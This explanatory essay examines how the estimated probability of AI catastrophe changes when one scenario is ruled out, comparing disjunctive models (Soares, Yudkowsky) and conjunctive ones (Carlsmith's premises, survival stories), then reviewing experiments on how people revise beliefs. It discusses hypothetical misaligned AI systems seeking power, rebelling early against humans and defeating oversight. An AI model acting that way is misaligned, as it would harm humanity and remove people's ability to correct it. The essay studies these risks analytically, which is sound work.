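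They also point out that prevention changes the mix of catastrophes that remain. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance of a moderate catastrophe, which does permanent damage 10% of the time, and a 0.1 chance of a severe one, which does so 50% of the time. The risk of permanent damage is 0.03 + 0.05, or 0.08, and 20% of catastrophes cause it. If governments prevent all the moderate ones, the risk falls to 0.05, but the share of catastrophes that cause permanent damage rises to 50%. A forecaster who looked only at that share would wrongly think the risk had risen.

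### A list of things that must go right

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. In 2022 he put the probability of ruin from AGI within our lifetimes above 90% and called the risk disjunctive. He supported this by listing things that need to go right, rather than catastrophes that could happen.

Some of the conditions concern the state of the world, for instance that at least one leading organisation has enough time to build AGI and align it. Others concern technical work, where researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The rest concern the first organisation to build AGI, whose managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one, perhaps under great pressure, and keep the technology from leaking. Soares leaves misuse out of the estimate because he is fairly optimistic about it if everything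 else goes well.

If survival requires four independent conditions, each with a probability of 0.5, the probability that all four hold is 0.0625, and the risk of ruin is about 0.94. If one of the conditions is shown to be unnecessary, the chance of survival doubles to 0.125, but the risk of ruin is still 0.875.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) quotes a listener, Jack Rabuck, who offered an explanation for a disagreement in a long podcast interview. In his account, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, seemed to think that human extinction would require every event in a chain to happen, while his guest, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought this was true of human survival.

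Soares's list is mostly about time, competence and coordination, so refuting one takeover story does not directly challenge it. The refutation might still affect the list indirectly. One difficulty Soares describes is that researchers must do much of the work without an actual AGI to study. If AI cannot improve suddenly, they may have longer to learn from weaker systems, which would make several of his conditions easier to meet.

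Soares anticipates and accepts the objection that his conditions are correlated. Solving one problem is evidence that humanity can solve others, so survival is more likely than the product of the separate probabilities. Adding more conditions can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks he is unlikely to be wrong, and cites as evidence the US government's response to COVID-19, including a ban on private testing.

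Correlation between the conditions can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be competent, with a 0.9 chance of meeting each of the four conditions, or incompetent, with a 0.1 chance. Each condition still has a probability of 0.5, but the risk of ruin is 0.67, compared with 0.94 if the conditions were independent. Showing that one condition is unnecessary lowers the risk to about 0.64. If people actually meet one condition, the risk falls to 0.34, because their success suggests they are competent enough to meet the others.

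Another critic objected that the argument tacitly assumes an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. If people have a 0.3 chance of defeating such a system and avoiding ruin afterwards, the original 0.94 falls to 0.94 × 0.7, or about 0.66. Soares's list therefore depends on a separate argument that a sufficiently capable AI would win.

### An opponent that finds another way

Yudkowsky had been working on that argument since at least 2008, when he wrote about the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky couldn't predict the moves in a game between Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster, but he could predict that Kasparov would win, because he knew what Kasparov was trying to achieve and how good he was at it. In another example, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city, and he expects to get there without knowing which turns the friend will take.

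He and Soares use the comparison again, with the chess program Stockfish 17 as the opponent, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page accompanying their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, but the easier it is to predict that it will reach whatever destination it is steering toward. A person's belief about who will win is then more than the sum of her guesses about the moves. It resembles the undivided belief in Shafer's theory, which stays on the remaining routes when one drops out.

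MIRI expects a bad outcome because of instrumental convergence, under which an AI would treat people as both a resource to gather and a threat to remove. The same post quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks most outcomes are terrible once the intelligence that matters is no longer human, even if one rejects most of the detailed assumptions.

To see the effect of ruling out one route, suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a misaligned AI system far more capable than humanity will exist. It would have ten possible ways to take over, each with an independent 0.5 chance of working, and would need only one to work.

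| What people learn | Chance of such a system | Chance that it has a way to win | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| One way will not work | 0.50 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| Such a system is half as likely as they thought | 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.25 |
| Each way works with a probability of only 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Ruling out one route lowers the total risk by 0.05 percentage points. If the model is right, the particular route matters little, but only when the evidence against it doesn't bear on the system's capability or goals. A closed street hardly matters to Yudkowsky's passenger, because the driver will go round it. An empty fuel tank would matter a great deal, as would learning that the driver is going to the beach.

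Evidence against one route to AI catastrophe may or may not count against others. Suppose analysts conclude that an AI system could not take over using an engineered virus. If they conclude this because laboratories now screen orders for dangerous DNA, the system's other options are unaffected. But if the reason is that nobody, however intelligent, can design such a virus without years of experiments, other plans that depend on new technology probably face the same delay, and the total risk should fall by much more than a twentieth of a point.

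Chess makes the argument look stronger than it is in other settings. The rules fix both players' goals and give them equal pieces, and Kasparov and Stockfish have long records of winning. An amateur who gave himself about one chance in 1.3 million against Stockfish 14 noted that he could obviously win if the program had only a king and three pawns. An AI system that began with few resources might likewise need more than superior intelligence to defeat people who control power stations and armies.

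Finding one kind of problem that an AI system handles badly is weak evidence that people would win a conflict with it. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a chess position in which Stockfish overrated an advantage in pieces and recommended moves that led only to a draw, but Stockfish still beats any human.

### titotal's bullseye essay

In *The bullseye framework* (2023), a computational physicist writing as titotal also questions capability and goals directly. titotal argues that a takeover requires an AI system that is both motivated to kill or enslave humanity and able to do it. Developers are trying to hit one target, a system without such motives, while AI progress moves toward another, a system capable of conquest. People are safe as long as AI systems lack either the motive or the ability.

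On ability, titotal argues that any plan for world domination would include steps that no computer can calculate in advance. For example, solving the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for even a few atoms could require more memory than there are atoms in the universe. Approximations help, but a planner can only find out whether they are good enough by experimenting, which takes time and might alert people. titotal also argues that early AGI will have bugs, especially in tasks that nobody tested it on, such as conquest.

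On goals, titotal disputes the assumption that an AI system will pursue some fixed aim to the utmost. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to conquer the world, but one that only has to do a reasonable job of making paperclips by Friday does not, and developers are more likely to select for the second kind. The restrictions developers impose only have to make rebellion too difficult to achieve with the resources available, not unthinkable.

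One reply was that titotal had removed scenarios without offering one in which people survive. This complaint fits titotal less well than it would fit a critic who ruled out only a few named routes, since the unlisted ones would remain. The argument that long-range plans need slow and visible experiments also counts against takeovers nobody has thought of. The essay also ends with two sketches of a safe future. In one, AI surpasses people at every task, but different specialised systems do different tasks.

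A better objection is that titotal's premises may be wrong, or true only for a while. The essay offers an incomplete case that AGI will be unable to take over, "at least early on", and titotal is less confident about AGI's goals. The essay's optimism about later systems depends partly on "warning shots". An AI system might rebel too early because it expects a more powerful rival to overtake it. People would then defeat it, learn from the attempt and tighten their safeguards.

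Sotala treats a nearly identical event as a route to catastrophe. In "the wars of the desperate AIs", several systems attack despite poor odds because they might soon be overtaken, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Both accounts could be correct. An early rebellion that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe by Sotala's definition, but it might also make extinction less likely by alarming governments. Soares doubts that it would alarm them enough, again citing COVID-19. So whether an early failed takeover raises or lowers someone's estimate of the total risk depends on what they count as a catastrophe and how well they expect governments to respond.

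### Whether evidence can move the estimate

If refuting one route hardly changes the total risk, critics can reasonably ask whether anything would change it. Patel pressed Yudkowsky for predictions that would test his reasoning. Rabuck argued in Yudkowsky's defence that when most paths lead to the same end, knowing the end doesn't help predict the path. This explains well why Yudkowsky had few predictions, but it also means that events along the way can do little to confirm his view unless they reveal something about AI's capabilities or goals.

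One reader of Soares's argument contrasted it with the case against perpetual motion machines. People can be very confident that nobody will build one in the next century because the laws of physics rule out every design, including those nobody has imagined, not because they can list many ways a machine might break. The reader saw no comparable law for AI and named several developments that could make Soares's model inapplicable, such as a decades-long stall in deep learning, effective regulation, or alignment turning out to be easy.

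Another reader replied that the stall had less than a 5% chance, and that easy alignment and regulation that prevents disaster each had less than a 10% chance. These estimates leave at least a 75% chance that none of the three happens. The second reader agreed that the list ruled out a probability of ruin above 95%, but not one above 50%.

The pessimists have also said what would change their minds. MIRI's 2023 post says its writer would be "outright optimistic" on learning that AGI was 200 years away. Soares knows of only one thing that could overturn his whole argument, which is humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. A review in Lawfare says Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.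 Good evidence on any of these could lower the total risk far more than ruling out a single route.

Evidence could change such a view, so a fairer criticism is that the evidence these writers name is hard to get in time. Nobody is likely to establish next year that AGI is two centuries away, and people may not learn whether a superhuman AI could defeat them until it is too late to act on the answer. Developers' competence is easier to observe, because they either catch dangerous behaviour before releasing a system or they don't.

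The capable-opponent argument applies in both directions. In the example with ten ways to win, learning that one way is closed lowers the total by a twentieth of a percentage point, and learning that it is open raises the total by the same amount. Someone who dismisses a refuted bioweapon scenario as a detail cannot treat a newly plausible one as a major reason for alarm, unless it shows that AI systems are more capable, or have more dangerous goals, than she had thought.

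## AI risk modelled as a chain of conditions

Ruling out one of an AI system's ten ways to take over hardly changed the total risk. In a conjunctive model, losing one condition matters far more, because the probability of a catastrophe is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(K₁) × P(K₂ | K₁) × P(K₃ | K₁ and K₂) × …

Each factor is the probability that one condition holds, given that all the earlier ones do. Halving any one factor halves the product if the others stay the same. If any condition turns out to be false, the product is zero.

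### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) sets out a much-discussed argument of this form. It concerns "APS" systems, which have advanced capability (they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion), agentic planning (they make and carry out plans) and strategic awareness (they understand what they could do with power over people). The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and Carlsmith gives his credence in each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

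| Premise | Credence | Product if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 0.65 | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 6.4% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 7.9% |
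| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 12.8% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5.4% |

The six credences multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. The last column divides this product by the credence in each premise, which gives the result if that premise were certain. The result would rise most if premise 3 or 5 were certain, but halving the credence in any of the six would lower it to 2.6%.

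In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the overall figure, and many different changes to the premises could produce a similar one. For example, raising the first two premises to 100% would bring the product to 9.9%, and raising premises 3 and 5 to 60% each would bring it to 11.6%. Carlsmith had warned that his estimate was unstable. It varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind, and between about 1% and 40% when he entered low or high values for every premise.

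Reviewers of the report disagreed even more. One gave the premises 55, 80, 50, 40, 50 and 80%, for a total of 3.5%. Another wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. This reviewer gave 0.1% to premise 3 and 0.5% to premise 5, and arrived at a total of 0.00002%. With Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3, that total would have been 400 times as high but still below 0.01%.

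A sudden takeover by one AI system is not among the premises. Carlsmith's concern is that people lose power, whether to one system or to many, and he writes that how AI takes off doesn't settle how large the risk is. But he thinks rapid progress would leave less time to correct mistakes, so evidence that no system can pull far ahead of its rivals might lower the probability of premise 5 from 0.40 to, say, 0.30, and the product from 5.1% to 3.9%.

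Premise 5 also covers many alternatives. Carlsmith lists ways AI systems might gain power, including breaking into computers, making or stealing money, controlling automated factories, and paying, persuading or threatening people. Ruling out one of these lowers the total risk only as far as it lowers the probability of premise 5, so it can affect the result of a chain of conditions almost as little as it would affect the result of a long list of scenarios.

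### One project and many

One participant in the debate over Soares's list argued that AI risk is both conjunctive and disjunctive. Each AGI project causes a catastrophe only if several things go wrong, but the world will probably see many projects, and one catastrophe is enough. The participant gave these probabilities for the first project, each assuming the steps before it:

- the system pursues goals in a way that would give it a reason to take over if misaligned (0.35)
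- its developers fail to align it (0.25)
- it gains access to real-world resources (0.75)
- it is powerful enough to take over or otherwise cause a catastrophe (0.8)

The product is 0.0525. Much more pessimistic estimates of 0.65, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.95 give 0.45, so even then people would be more likely than not to survive the first project. The participant estimated the risk from all projects over time at about 25%.

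The third step shows two ways a condition can drop out of the calculation. If developers never try to confine the system, the step is certain to hold, and the risk from the first project rises to 0.07. If they are sure to confine it successfully, the step cannot hold, and the risk from that project falls to zero.

If a step is false, the effect on the risk from all projects depends on whether it is false for every project or only some. Suppose there are five projects, each with the same probabilities as the first. If they are independent, the risk that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9475⁵, or 0.24. This is close to the participant's 25%, although that estimate assumed many more projects, with correlated outcomes and methods that improve with practice. Perfect confinement at one of the five projects would lower the risk to 0.19.

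But the first step may be a fact about AGI in general, so that either all such systems would have a reason to take over if misaligned or none would. If all would, each project has a 0.15 chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk from all five is then 0.35 × (1 − 0.85⁵), or 0.19, and adding more projects could not raise it above 0.35. Discovering that the first step is false would eliminate the risk from all five projects, whereas in the independent version, discovering this about one project's system would not change the risk from the other four.

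### When a false condition makes the total zero

Refuting a condition brings the total risk to zero only if every route passes through it, including routes nobody has listed. Carlsmith doesn't claim that every route passes through his premises. He calls the product of their probabilities a lower bound even on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070, because someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, or less advanced systems might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also leaves out misuse, and misaligned AI that causes a catastrophe without seeking power. He writes that if one of the premises proved false, he would feel much less worried, "at least for the next half-century".

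In the running example, there is a 0.60 probability that AI systems can do much of the work through which people now run their societies. Sudden takeover and gradual loss of control both require this condition. In this example, however, half the probability of misuse and half the probability of unlisted routes come from scenarios that do not require it.

| Possibility | Condition true | Condition false | After learning that it is false |
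|---|---|---|---|
| A: sudden takeover | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B: gradual loss of control | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C: deliberate misuse | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| U: unlisted route | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| S: no AI catastrophe | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| All catastrophes | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Learning that the condition is false halves the total risk, from 0.50 to 0.25. This is a little lower than the 0.286 that follows from refuting A and B separately, because ruling out the condition also removes half of the risk from misuse and unlisted routes but only 40% of the safe futures. The risk from misuse still rises from 0.10 to 0.125.

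Refuting the condition would reduce the total risk to zero only if misuse and the unlisted routes also depended on it. That is hard to check for routes nobody has thought of. Some conditions are required for every route by definition, such as "AI will have large effects on the world", but these are so broad that nobody is likely to refute them.

### Whether long chains deserve low estimates

Some sceptics think the length of these arguments is a reason to doubt them. One complained that when someone offers a reason why AI might not cause a catastrophe, an advocate often gives a counterargument of uncertain quality and then proceeds as if the reason had no force. Small doubts about each counterargument add up. If there are five independent reasons to expect safety, and the counterargument to each has a 0.8 chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 0.33. This doesn't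 make the risk 0.33, because a reason to expect safety can survive its counterargument and still be too weak to prevent a catastrophe.

Carlsmith has a similar doubt about his own argument. It feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways their authors never discussed.

Other sceptics dispute a single premise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the argument from power-seeking needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences supports a strong enough version. This removes one argument for expecting a catastrophe from power-seeking AI, but doesn't show that such a catastrophe won't happen. A reader who is convinced might therefore lower the probability of premise 3 in Carlsmith's chain from 0.40 to, say, 0.10,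 but not to zero. The chain's overall probability would then be 1.3%.

Defenders of high estimates reply that multiplying probabilities across many stages tends to underestimate the risk. Yudkowsky named this the "multiple-stage fallacy", and Carlsmith discusses several versions of the worry.

People are often reluctant to call anything almost certain, so each extra condition pushes their product further below the correct one. Suppose ten conditions each have a probability of 0.95, given the earlier ones, and a cautious forecaster gives each of them 0.8. The forecaster arrives at 0.11, when the right answer is 0.60.

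People may also fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier conditions were true. Suppose a jar contains jelly beans of a single color, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance of drawing 100 blue ones in a row is 1/3, because the first draw reveals the color of all the others. Treating the draws as independent, each with a probability of 1/3, gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Similarly, in a future where AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people would know that their safeguards and governments had failed at least once. The chance of a further failure is probably higher in that future than it looks from the present.

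A chain can also treat an optional stage as a requirement, as Carlsmith accepts that his own does.

The multiplication rule is correct, so these criticisms apply to the numbers people put into it and to the claim that every stage is necessary. Carlsmith points out that an argument with fewer premises may just leave its conditions unstated, and that some events do need many things to happen. He checked his result with a three-premise version, whose credences of 65, 35 and 20% again give about 5%. He admits this was a weak test, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

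Lists of alternatives can produce the opposite error, as the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. Suppose ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a probability of 0.01, but a forecaster who dislikes extreme numbers gives each one 0.05. The estimated total risk is then 0.40 instead of 0.10.

The fallacy is a good reason to recheck each probability, but it can't be used to work out how far to raise them. Correlation between the stages can also lower the total more sharply, because the same evidence can count against several premises at once. If governments respond quickly and competently to an early AI accident, both premise 4 and premise 5 become less likely. Halving both probabilities would cut Carlsmith's product to a quarter of its original value.

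### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the same arithmetic to protections. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- technical plateau, in which scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful
- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make it so
- alignment, in which extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity
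- oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of doing so

One success is enough for survival, so a catastrophe requires all four to fail. The philosophers compare this to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. They don't count near-extinction or the loss of human autonomy as survival, and they consider a period of a few thousand years, so their results aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's figure for 2070.

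A pessimist who gives each story a 0.1 chance of success, given that the earlier ones have failed, puts the total risk at 0.9⁴, or 0.66. If the pessimist learns that one story cannot happen, only three factors of 0.9 remain and the risk rises to 0.73. The next table removes the most likely story from each of the other outlooks that Cappelen and his coauthors consider, or any one story if they are equally likely.

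| Outlook | Chances of success, in the order above | Total risk | Without the likeliest story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Alignment fan | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Pessimist | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Ruling out one survival story multiplies the strong optimist's risk by ten but the pessimist's by only 1.1, because the optimist relied on it far more. Cappelen and colleagues think strong optimism is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance to keep the total risk at 5% or less.

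The table has no entry for a takeover or a terrorist attack, so refuting a catastrophe scenario lowers the total risk only if it makes one of the survival stories more likely. A limit on self-improvement may only weakly support a technical plateau, because Cappelen and his coauthors argue that AI could threaten humanity without becoming superintelligent, for instance if millions of systems with roughly human abilities controlled much of the economy and many weapons. The pessimist might therefore raise the chance of a technical plateau only from 0.1 to 0.15, which would lower the total risk from 0.66 to 0.62.

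Preventing a smaller disaster could even raise the total risk. In one scenario from Cappelen and his coauthors, a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system defeats the same measure and destroys humanity. With invented numbers, suppose a moderate optimist thinks the measure would raise the chance that oversight works from 0.5 to 0.6 but lower the chance of a ban from 0.5 to 0.3. The total risk then rises from 0.0625 to 0.07 (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4). Cappelen and his coauthors don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing any one accident avoids its harm and may barely affect the chance of a ban.

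### A lower bound and an upper bound

Dung argues in a published commentary, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, that a list of catastrophe stories gives a lower bound on the total risk because it may omit some ways for things to go wrong. By the same reasoning, a list of survival stories gives an upper bound, since it may omit some ways for things to go right.

Dung describes a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned and beyond human control, where humanity survives because the other systems would stop any that tried to destroy it. This survival story fits the four categories poorly because AI has not reached a plateau, many of the systems are not aligned, and people are not overseeing them in the usual sense. If a pessimist who gives each of four survival stories a probability of 0.1 adds this as a fifth, also at 0.1, the total risk falls from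 0.66 to 0.59.

Cappelen and his coauthors count such worlds as a form of oversight, and also allow an entry called "other survival stories". Dung replies that a category that logically includes a scenario doesn't help if nobody thought of that scenario when estimating the category's probability. He also doubts that anybody can estimate the probability of a catch-all without some idea of what it contains. De Canson's physicist example shows that a record of overlooked possibilities would help, but adding an entry to the list doesn't provide that record.

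For the person in the running example, the named routes A, B and C give a lower bound of 0.40. If she also accepts the pessimist's figures for the survival stories, using the same definition of catastrophe and the same period, her upper bound is 0.66. Her total of 0.50 lies between the two bounds. When she learns that A is false, the lower bound falls to 0.25 / 0.85, or 0.29. The upper bound stays at 0.66 unless she decides that one of the survival stories has become more likely.

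Her old total of 0.50 is still within the range, so the bounds alone don't require her to change it. Conditioning does require her to lower it to 0.412, because she had assigned 0.15 of the total to A. Someone who had reached 0.50 by thinking about survival stories, without deciding how much of it came from A, could reasonably leave the total unchanged after refuting a catastrophe story. Lowering the lower bound therefore doesn't by itself show that the total is lower.

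Dung recommends using both methods, partly because comparing their results can expose a mistake. If the same person accepted the moderate optimist's figures, her upper bound of 0.06 would be below her lower bound of 0.40, and she would have to revise at least one set of figures.

However, the bounds are only as accurate as the estimates for the listed stories. Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound if his credences are accurate. The reviewer who gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1% would say 5% is far above the true risk, even after adding the scenarios Carlsmith left out.

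### Rewriting a chain as a list

Any chain of conditions for a catastrophe is also a list of ways to avoid one, since "not (K₁ and K₂)" means the same as "not K₁ or not K₂". Carlsmith restates his own argument this way, so that humanity avoids the catastrophe if APS systems prove impossible or too expensive to build, if nobody has a strong incentive to build them, or if any of the other four premises fails. On his credences, the first premise to fail is premise 1 in 35% of futures, premise 2 in 13%, premise 3 in 31%, premise 4 in 7%, premise 5 in 8% and premise 6 in 0.3%. These add up to about 95%, and the remaining 5% is the probability that all six premises hold.

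The number of conditions or routes doesn't show whether the event is likely either. If ten conditions each have a probability of 0.99 given the earlier ones, the probability that they all hold is about 0.90. Ten independent routes with a probability of 0.001 each give a total risk of only about 0.01.

The form of the argument still affects which outcome people treat as the default. One critic of Carlsmith's estimate objected that he assumes people will be fine and then asks what would have to go wrong. A reviewer of his report similarly thought he should have asked how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and expected the report's framing to make readers underestimate the risk.

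But a list of dangers can also rest on hidden assumptions. One version of Soares's argument holds that humanity is doomed if any one of three conditions is met: it has less than 20 years to prepare for AGI, alignment isn't fairly easy, or researchers don't approach the problem competently. A defender of lower estimates replied that, for this argument to work, each condition would have to make doom very likely even if the other two went well. It is far from obvious that 20 years would be too little if competent researchers faced a fairly easy problem. Someone who thinks catastrophe requires both a short deadline and a hard problem is again treating the risk as a chain of conditions.

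Whichever form people choose, they still have to work out which routes depend on the same condition. Carlsmith's chain, the four-step estimate and MIRI's case for ruin all rely on the idea that capable AI systems would have reasons to seek power. If that idea proved false, all three would be much weaker, but a terrorist group with an AI-designed pathogen would be just as dangerous.

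## Experiments on how people revise after a hypothesis is eliminated

The person who no longer fears a sudden takeover should use conditioning to reassign the 0.15 probability she had given it. Psychologists have studied what people actually do in similar situations, often by asking students to solve fictional murder cases.

In 1985 Lori Robinson and Reid Hastie published experiments in which people read a murder mystery, received clues one at a time and rated each suspect's probability of guilt. Robinson, by then publishing as Van Wallendael, and Hastie later wrote that people tended to change only the rating of the suspect a clue was about. They often left the other ratings unchanged even when a clue cleared a suspect completely. Someone who gives four suspects 25% each and learns that one has an alibi should raise the other three to 33%. If she leaves them at 25%, her ratings sum to 75%,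 although she knows one of the three is guilty.

Van Wallendael found a similar pattern in 1989 when she added suspects to a case. Unchanged ratings keep their ratios to one another, as reverse Bayesianism requires, but they don't fall to make room for the new suspect. They are therefore poor evidence that people follow that rule.

### Three explanations for ratings that don't move

The simplest explanation is that people don't know the rules of probability. Van Wallendael and Hastie suspected that the cause was how people mentally represent the suspects, and compared three accounts.

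On the Bayesian account, the suspects' probabilities add up to a fixed total, so clearing one suspect makes the others more likely. On an account based on Shafer's belief functions, support for the cleared suspect passes to the others as a set, so people could sensibly leave each individual rating unchanged. A computer model that used belief functions had already behaved much like the people in the 1985 experiments. On the third account, people judge each suspect separately, on the evidence for and against that suspect, so an alibi for one doesn't affect how they judge the others.

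We can't tell from ratings alone whether people use belief functions or treat each suspect as a separate question, so Van Wallendael and Hastie also counted how many clues people asked for. If people use a shared pool or belief functions, clearing a suspect brings them closer to a solution, so they should need less further information. If they treat each suspect as a separate question, they should need as much information about the others as before.

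Forty students at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte read "The Murdered Banker", which had either three or four suspects. They knew that exactly one suspect was guilty. They chose clues from a grid that listed the suspects and five kinds of information, such as motives and whereabouts, and stopped when they felt reasonably certain. Before the first clue, half of them saw a news flash that gave one suspect an airtight alibi. These students requested 2.37 clues for each remaining suspect, compared with 1.99 for the same suspects among students who saw no alibi. The difference was not statistically significant, and a shared pool would have produced a difference in the opposite direction.

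The students didn't adjust their ratings like shares of a fixed total either. Excluding the alibi, there were 189 cases in which a clue led a student to change at least one rating. In 35% of these, the student changed only the rating of the suspect the clue was about. In another 13%, the student raised several ratings without lowering any, or lowered several without raising any. In the other 52%, the student raised some ratings and lowered others, but rarely in the right proportions. Students fairly often named a killer at 90% while rating someone else at 80% or 85%. Forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation, since the computer displayed all the ratings together and let students correct them.

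### Later alibis and shared clues

An alibi early in a case is a weak test of belief functions, because most of a person's belief may still be on "one of these people", and removing one name from that set changes little. Later, some belief should have moved to smaller sets such as "Kitty or Rita", so an alibi for Kitty should directly increase belief that Rita is guilty.

Van Wallendael and Hastie therefore gave 120 students at Northwestern University two mysteries with five suspects each and varied when the alibi arrived. Students who received it after 5 clues requested an average of 13.22 clues in total, and those who received it after 10 requested 12.42. The difference was again not significant. A third version, with the alibi after 15 clues, failed because most students had already named a killer by then.

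About 47% of the revisions in this experiment came with no opposite change in another suspect's rating. The researchers also compared the change in the target suspect's rating with the combined change in all the others. For a Bayesian, whatever one suspect gains the others lose, so the correlation is −1. The students' correlations were −0.30 with the early alibi and −0.28 with the late one. The slopes were about −0.3, so when a clue raised one suspect's rating by ten points, the others together typically fell by about three.

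Another possible explanation for these results is that students who saw an alibi realised the case had become easier and decided to be more certain before answering. In the Northwestern experiment, 70% of those who saw an alibi early and 57% of those who saw one late picked the suspect the evidence favoured, compared with 26% of those who never saw one. Van Wallendael and Hastie accept that this explanation can't be lightly dismissed.

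So in their last experiment they fixed the number of clues at 15, and students could no longer choose when to stop. They also tried to make another 120 students think about sets of suspects by having some clues concern more than one suspect. One such clue, that Alice had learned about herbicides from the gardener, Brad, implicated both. If people use belief functions, shared clues should put belief on pairs, and later evidence against one member of a pair should then raise belief in the other's guilt. But students made about four revisions per case without an offsetting change, whether none, 20% or 40% of the available clues were shared (4.00, 4.25 and 4.02). Correlations in the groups ranged from −0.14 to −0.45. Students who were given clues did no worse than those who chose their own.

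The results favour the account on which each suspect is a separate question, but Van Wallendael and Hastie call the evidence "hardly conclusive". That account predicts no difference in any comparison, and an experiment can fail to find a difference for many reasons. One result also fits belief functions better. In the Northwestern experiment with varied timing, revisions without an offsetting change became rarer as clues accumulated, as they should if belief settles on smaller sets of suspects. The separate-questions account can explain this only by assuming that people change their approach partway through a case.

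People may shift probability from one suspect to the other when only two remain. Among the Charlotte students, the correlation was strongest (−0.415) in the group that began with three suspects and lost one to the alibi, though that group was small and the result fell just short of statistical significance. Earlier studies had also suggested that many people divide probability properly only between two hypotheses. Evidence against one of two suspects is plainly evidence for the other, whereas with five suspects people have to work out how much each of the other four should gain.

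*Selective hypothesis testing* (Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues, 1998) describes a habit that could produce these results. People often test one hypothesis at a time against a standard, and look for another only if it fails. Asked who will win a basketball championship, someone may check whether the Chicago Bulls look like champions and never compare them with other teams. The review describes this approach as efficient and often good enough. A person who works this way and rules out a sudden AI takeover may next consider gradual loss of control and find it convincing without comparing it with other routes. She would appear to have transferred probability from the first route to the second, although she had only judged each one separately.

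### When the estimates have to sum to 1

The students who solved murder mysteries could give any ratings they liked. But in *Category-based updating*, Zhao and Osherson (2014) used a computer program that accepted only estimates that summed to 1, so when a possibility was ruled out, participants had to reassign its probability to the others.

They introduce the question with Agatha Christie's detective Miss Marple, who saw a crime from a distance and thinks the culprit was a man. She assigns a total probability of 0.70 to four male suspects and 0.30 to four female ones. Then David, who had 0.18, turns out to have an alibi. Conditioning on this lowers the men's total to 0.52 / 0.82, or 0.634. But Miss Marple is still just as confident that she saw a man, so she keeps the men's total at 0.70 and divides David's share among the other three men.

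To test whether people reason like this, Zhao and Osherson showed 41 Princeton students a rapid series of 100 random draws from eight objects, which differed in colour, shape and line. The computer then made one more draw in secret. Students estimated the probability that each object was the hidden one, learned that one particular object was not it, and gave new estimates. The analysis covered trials in which a student had rated all four objects of one kind, such as the blue ones, as more probable than all four of the other kind.

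When the excluded object belonged to the likelier group, students tended to keep its probability within that group. Their answers were closer to Miss Marple's method than to conditioning in 91 of 131 trials, and in 43% of these trials they left the group's total unchanged. When the excluded object came from the less likely group, answers were closer to conditioning in 78 of 124 trials. Zhao and Osherson think most people compromised between the two methods. Another experiment, in which students judged familiar products such as headphones and GPS devices, also suggested that people tend to keep probability within a salient category.

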